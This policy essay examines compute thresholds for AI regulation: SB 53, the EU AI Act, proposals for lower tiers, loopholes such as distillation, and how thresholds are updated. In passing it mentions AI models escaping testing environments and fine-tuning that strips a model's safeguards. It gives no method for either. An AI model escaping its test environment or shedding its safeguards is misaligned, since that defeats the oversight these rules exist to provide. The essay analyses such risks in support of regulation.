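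California went further in November, when Governor Newsom announced recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency and a group of outside experts. The recommendations would have the state set safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI that designs its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) advertises "Baseline standards for all AI developers". Read literally, this would remove the compute threshold for basic duties, a bigger change than adding a lower one. The announcement cites the recent escapes from testing environments as a reason for the changes, but like the Hugging Face incident, these escapes don't show that models below 10^26 are the problem.

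Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave more direct evidence in December, when he stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. If so, most of them wouldn't need a release report under SB 53. Anthropic has a reason to publicise this because it wants a lower threshold, but it also knows its own compute figures better than any outsider.

### The dispute over 10^25

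Sacks thinks a compute threshold of 10^25 is far too low. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he added on 30 November that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals.

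The size test in Anthropic's framework answers much of this. If the draft bill keeps that test, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would have no duties, whatever it trained. Sacks's word "eventually" still has some force, because the price of compute keeps falling and more companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as the industry grows. Some will be large software firms with models well behind the leaders, and they would have the same duties as OpenAI. A second compute threshold could help these firms by leaving them with the lighter duties until they trained a larger model.

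Sacks's and McCandlish's figures are hard to reconcile. If most new models from a leading laboratory use less than 10^26, they use less than ten times the 10^25 threshold, not a hundred times. Both could be right if a few flagship models are enormous and the rest are much smaller, or if the two are counting different stages of training. Outsiders can't easily check, because laboratories rarely publish their training compute. A light reporting duty at 10^25 would provide the figures both sides lack, which is a practical argument for it even for people who think Sacks is right about the heavy duties.

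Since SB 1047, open-source developers have had a different objection, that some duties require control over the model that they don't have. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy, alter and run the model, and the developer can't recall those copies or supervise their use. A reporting duty at a lower threshold would be a modest burden for these developers, but duties to prevent misuse at that threshold could make it very hard to publish a model like B. An exemption for small companies wouldn't help a large company that wanted to publish one.

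## The objections to compute tiers and the replies

Critics object that compute is a poor measure of risk, that developers will evade any threshold, that tiers are complicated and that fixed numbers go out of date. Most of these objections apply equally to a law with one threshold, so they matter here only if adding a second would make the problem better or worse.

### A weak proxy for risk

The best-known critique is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Small models also keep catching up with large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter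 version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

Some of this evidence is about model size, which isn't the same as compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the shortcut formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama took 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as many. Llama still did better, and it came out only seven months later.

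Since then the problem has grown. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated how much training compute a developer can save with various techniques while keeping a model about as capable. They caution that the experiments they relied on weren't designed to measure those savings.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
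| Training a new model with the help of an existing one, as in distillation | Up to 10 times |
| Enlarging a model that is already trained | 20% to 76% |
| Spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer | About 100 times |
| Spending 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more on each answer, in maths and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Few customers would pay a thousand times the usual price for an answer, but someone with a single dangerous question might. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more compute to answer a question might waste most of it. The paper also explains that lawmakers can't simply add inference compute to the training total, because whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how people used it.

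Distillation is the bigger difficulty for tiers, because a tenfold reduction in compute is the whole gap between 10^25 and 10^26. Suppose model C's developer uses 2.4 × 10^25 operations to distil it into a smaller model that can do nearly everything C can. A law with one threshold at 10^26 would not cover the smaller model. Adding a second threshold at 10^25 would cover it, but only in the lighter tier, alongside model B. Further thresholds in between, such as one at 3 × 10^25, would sort models more finely than a measure based on compute allows.

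Some technical advances don't weaken compute as a measure. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training methods that help large runs much more than small ones. In one made-up example, a new design improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Davidson is writing about how fast AI could speed up its own development and doesn't discuss regulation. But if such methods are common, they widen the capability gap between large and small models trained in the same year. Compute could then remain a fairly good way to rank each year's models, even as models trained with any given amount of compute become more capable over time.

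Defenders of thresholds mostly reply, as Heim and Koessler do, that compute only has to pick out models for closer inspection. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of thousands of models that almost certainly pose no danger, and start-ups would suffer most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are weaker indicators of capability and often can't be measured until after release.

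This is a good defence of one threshold but a weaker defence of a second, because test results are a better guide than compute to the safeguards a model needs, except for duties that start during training. The filter also has to catch the dangerous models, and if McCandlish's account is right, a filter at 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released this year. So compute's weakness as a proxy is mainly a reason not to attach expensive duties to a high threshold. If a low threshold with light duties catches a model by mistake, the developer only has to file a report.

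### Stopping just below the line

A developer can avoid a duty by ending its training run early or moving some of the work into a stage that the law doesn't count. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds give companies another reason to find ways of using less compute. Companies already have a strong reason to do so, because compute is expensive.

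Lawmakers can close off some of these routes by adding up the compute from every stage of training. Suppose a developer trains model A with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and later adds 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. A law that counted only the initial run would put the model below a 10^25 threshold. The EU counts both stages, which total 1.03 × 10^25, so the developer would have to notify the Commission.

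Applying a threshold gets harder when a different company does the extra training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider with its own duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For model B, that is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about $8.4 million at Heim and Koessler's price. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 operations for an original model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one that doesn't.

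These fallback figures can be much stricter than the main rule. Someone modifying model A could use 2.1 × 10^24 operations if they knew A's total, but only 3.3 × 10^22 (about $23,000 of compute) if they didn't. A business customer could therefore take on duties because its supplier didn't disclose that total.

Pistillo and Villalobos would set the limit below the Commission's one third. They find that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and recommend counting it above 15%. But the improvement is only about 2%, so the Commission's limit isn't obviously too high. Adding compute tiers would do nothing about the more worrying modifications, which use far less compute than either limit. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the initial run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and a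 small amount can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

Distillation is also hard to detect with compute thresholds, since the EU doesn't count the compute used to train the parent model. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a developer might gain little by exploiting this, because the EU can classify a model by its capabilities instead. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes stricter limits to close the remaining gaps. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to build more powerful AI. MIRI would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would separately ban post-training above 10^23, so that nobody could avoid the limit on training runs by continuing to train an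 existing model.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of model create their own loophole. Hooker observed that the 2023 executive order's lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping that data under half of the total. Model D's developer could have done this by adding 5.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The extra compute would have cost about $210,000, and the model would still have been trained on the same amount of biological data.

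Replacing one large step with several small ones might give developers less reason to stay just below a threshold. The best-known evidence on this sort of behaviour comes from French employment law, where many rules begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, examines French firms from 1995 to 2007 and finds that an unusually large number stop just short of 50. It estimates that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. France also has lighter rules that start at lower headcounts, but the study concentrates on the step at 50. It therefore shows that a large step changes behaviour, but it doesn't test whether France would do better to split that step up.

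A simple calculation gives part of the answer. Suppose that stopping at a threshold costs a developer $1 million if it wanted to go 10% past it, $4 million if 20%, and $16 million if 40%. If lawmakers attach $16 million of duties to one threshold, developers that wanted to go up to 40% past it do better to stop. If lawmakers spread the same duties over four widely separated thresholds, with $4 million at each, only developers that wanted to go up to 20% past a threshold do better to stop there. If developers are spread evenly, twice as many stop short, but they give up much less on average, so the total value lost falls by half. Each also avoids only a quarter of the duties.

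Real tiers rarely differ so evenly in cost. In the earlier example, the light duties cost $200,000 and the heavy ones $20 million. On the same assumptions, only developers within about 5% of a new light threshold would be tempted to game it, while the temptation to game the heavy threshold would be almost as strong as before. Adding a cheap lower tier therefore has little effect on gaming either way.

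There are also far fewer AI developers than French firms, and the leading developers are competing to build the most capable model. If the largest runs really are near 10^27, stopping at 10^26 would hurt a leading company far more than any of the duties in force today. Companies that are some way behind would be more tempted to stop there.

### Complexity, and regulating companies instead

A second threshold adds hardly any measuring, because the developer still works out one total and compares it with two numbers. Working out the total is the hard part, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a law has to settle first. One is whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Another is whether all the compute used to run a model counts as training if the model goes on learning after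 release. A third is how to treat a case where a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold.

Extra thresholds produce more borderline cases. The European Commission allows a 30% error in compute estimates, so a model that used between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the threshold could be estimated as above or below it. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^27, one threshold would leave about 9% of them in doubt and two would leave about 18%. Each doubtful case takes up lawyers' and officials' time, but if the lower threshold carried light duties, many developers would probably just comply.

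Differences between jurisdictions are likely to create more work for developers than tiers within one jurisdiction. The three state laws share the 10^26 threshold, but a developer that also sells in Europe has to follow the Commission's counting rules and could get two different totals for the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected states to count compute differently, so that a model could be subject to the law in one state but not in another. So far, the states have copied one another. If each state added a lower tier at a different threshold, much of the simplicity of sharing one threshold would be lost.

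Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample law covers any developer that has spent, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare this with banking and insurance, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the firm. (Ball went on to work for the White House's science office after writing the paper.)

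The paper's best argument for regulating companies rather than models is that many of the dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an important algorithm from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might run dozens of small models together, each far below the threshold, and get something more capable than its flagship. Regulating the company would also cover small models that the usual thresholds probably miss. The paper's example is OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in maths and coding within months.

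This counts against compute thresholds in general, but it also weakens the case for tiers in particular. Security and staff vetting apply to a whole company. A developer that has trained A, B and C needs C's level of security anyway, so it saves little if the law requires less security for B. Lighter tiers mostly help companies whose largest model falls between the two thresholds.

A spending test has the same gap as an exemption for small companies, because a start-up that trained model C, or a small firm that distilled a leading model, could have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan might accept this, since they want to leave start-ups alone and concentrate scarce officials on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Sacks, who also worries about the burden on small developers, would presumably like leaving start-ups alone too. The two approaches can also be combined. The paper considers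 a law in which a model's compute brings its developer under supervision, and the duties then cover everything risky that the company does.

### Numbers that go stale

A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As companies spend more on training, ordinary models cross a threshold that lawmakers meant for exceptional ones. Better methods also let developers build dangerous models that stay below it.

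Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites separate projections by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known | Pistillo and Villalobos, from Epoch AI's data |
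| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| 2027 (forecast) | Not given | About 30 notable models | Epoch AI, cited by the Center for Data Innovation |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 | 81 | Kumar and Manning |
| 2030 (forecast) | Not given | More than 200 notable models | Epoch AI, cited by the Center for Data Innovation |

Secrecy makes all these counts uncertain. The 2028 figures are medians, and Kumar and Manning's range for 10^25 is 103 to 306. McCandlish's remark about Claude is a reason to be careful with the 10^26 column.

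In a law with thresholds at both 10^25 and 10^26, the upper tier may stop singling out a few exceptional models as more models cross into it. In April 2025, 2 of the roughly 30 models above 10^25 were also above 10^26. If the forecasts are roughly right, it will be 81 of 165, or about half, by the end of 2028. Lawmakers would then have to raise the upper threshold to single out the exceptional models again. A single threshold at 10^26 would have the same problem, and adding a lower tier doesn't solve it.

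Legislatures have chosen different bodies to update the thresholds. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency update its thresholds from January 2027. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* describes a Board of Frontier Models, made up of experts from across the industry, that would have updated them. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature must pass them before they take effect.

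There are good reasons to keep the number fixed. A developer has to book chips and raise money long before training ends, and it can't plan for duties that depend on a number an agency might change in the meantime. An agency that can lower a threshold can also extend its own authority to companies that no elected legislator voted to regulate. However, the Institute for Law & AI, which defends thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate, warns that numerical ones are especially likely to become obsolete. A legislature that acts slowly may leave a bad number in place for years. Advance notice, such as applying a new threshold only to training runs that begin at least six months later, would address much of the worry about planning but not the worry about agency power.

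The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argued in August 2026 that Congress should have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition of regulated models based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. In its view, an outdated threshold imposes audits and reports on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and can also leave out models that do.

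Another way is to define the threshold relative to other models, so that it adjusts automatically. Hooker suggests a percentile of each year's models, preferably using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Kumar and Manning look at a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, and forecast that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which regulators could plan their staffing around. But developers would need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which companies seldom publish. A more serious problem is that a competitor's larger run could exempt a model that is no safer than one already covered. If the largest run is 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26 and model C is above it. If a competitor then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and an identical copy of C trained the next day would be exempt.

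An early draft of SB 1047 tried to keep its threshold current by basing it on capability rather than a fixed amount of compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May 2024 version covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, models would have needed less compute to reach that level, and the law would still have covered them. But developers would have had to predict performance before training, and legislators replaced the clause with fixed numbers.

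With two thresholds, lawmakers could leave the low threshold for cheap reports in the statute, where developers can rely on it, and let an agency move the threshold for expensive duties as the largest models grow. Model C's developer would still have to file reports after the threshold for expensive duties had risen above the model's compute, so officials would at least know that the model existed.
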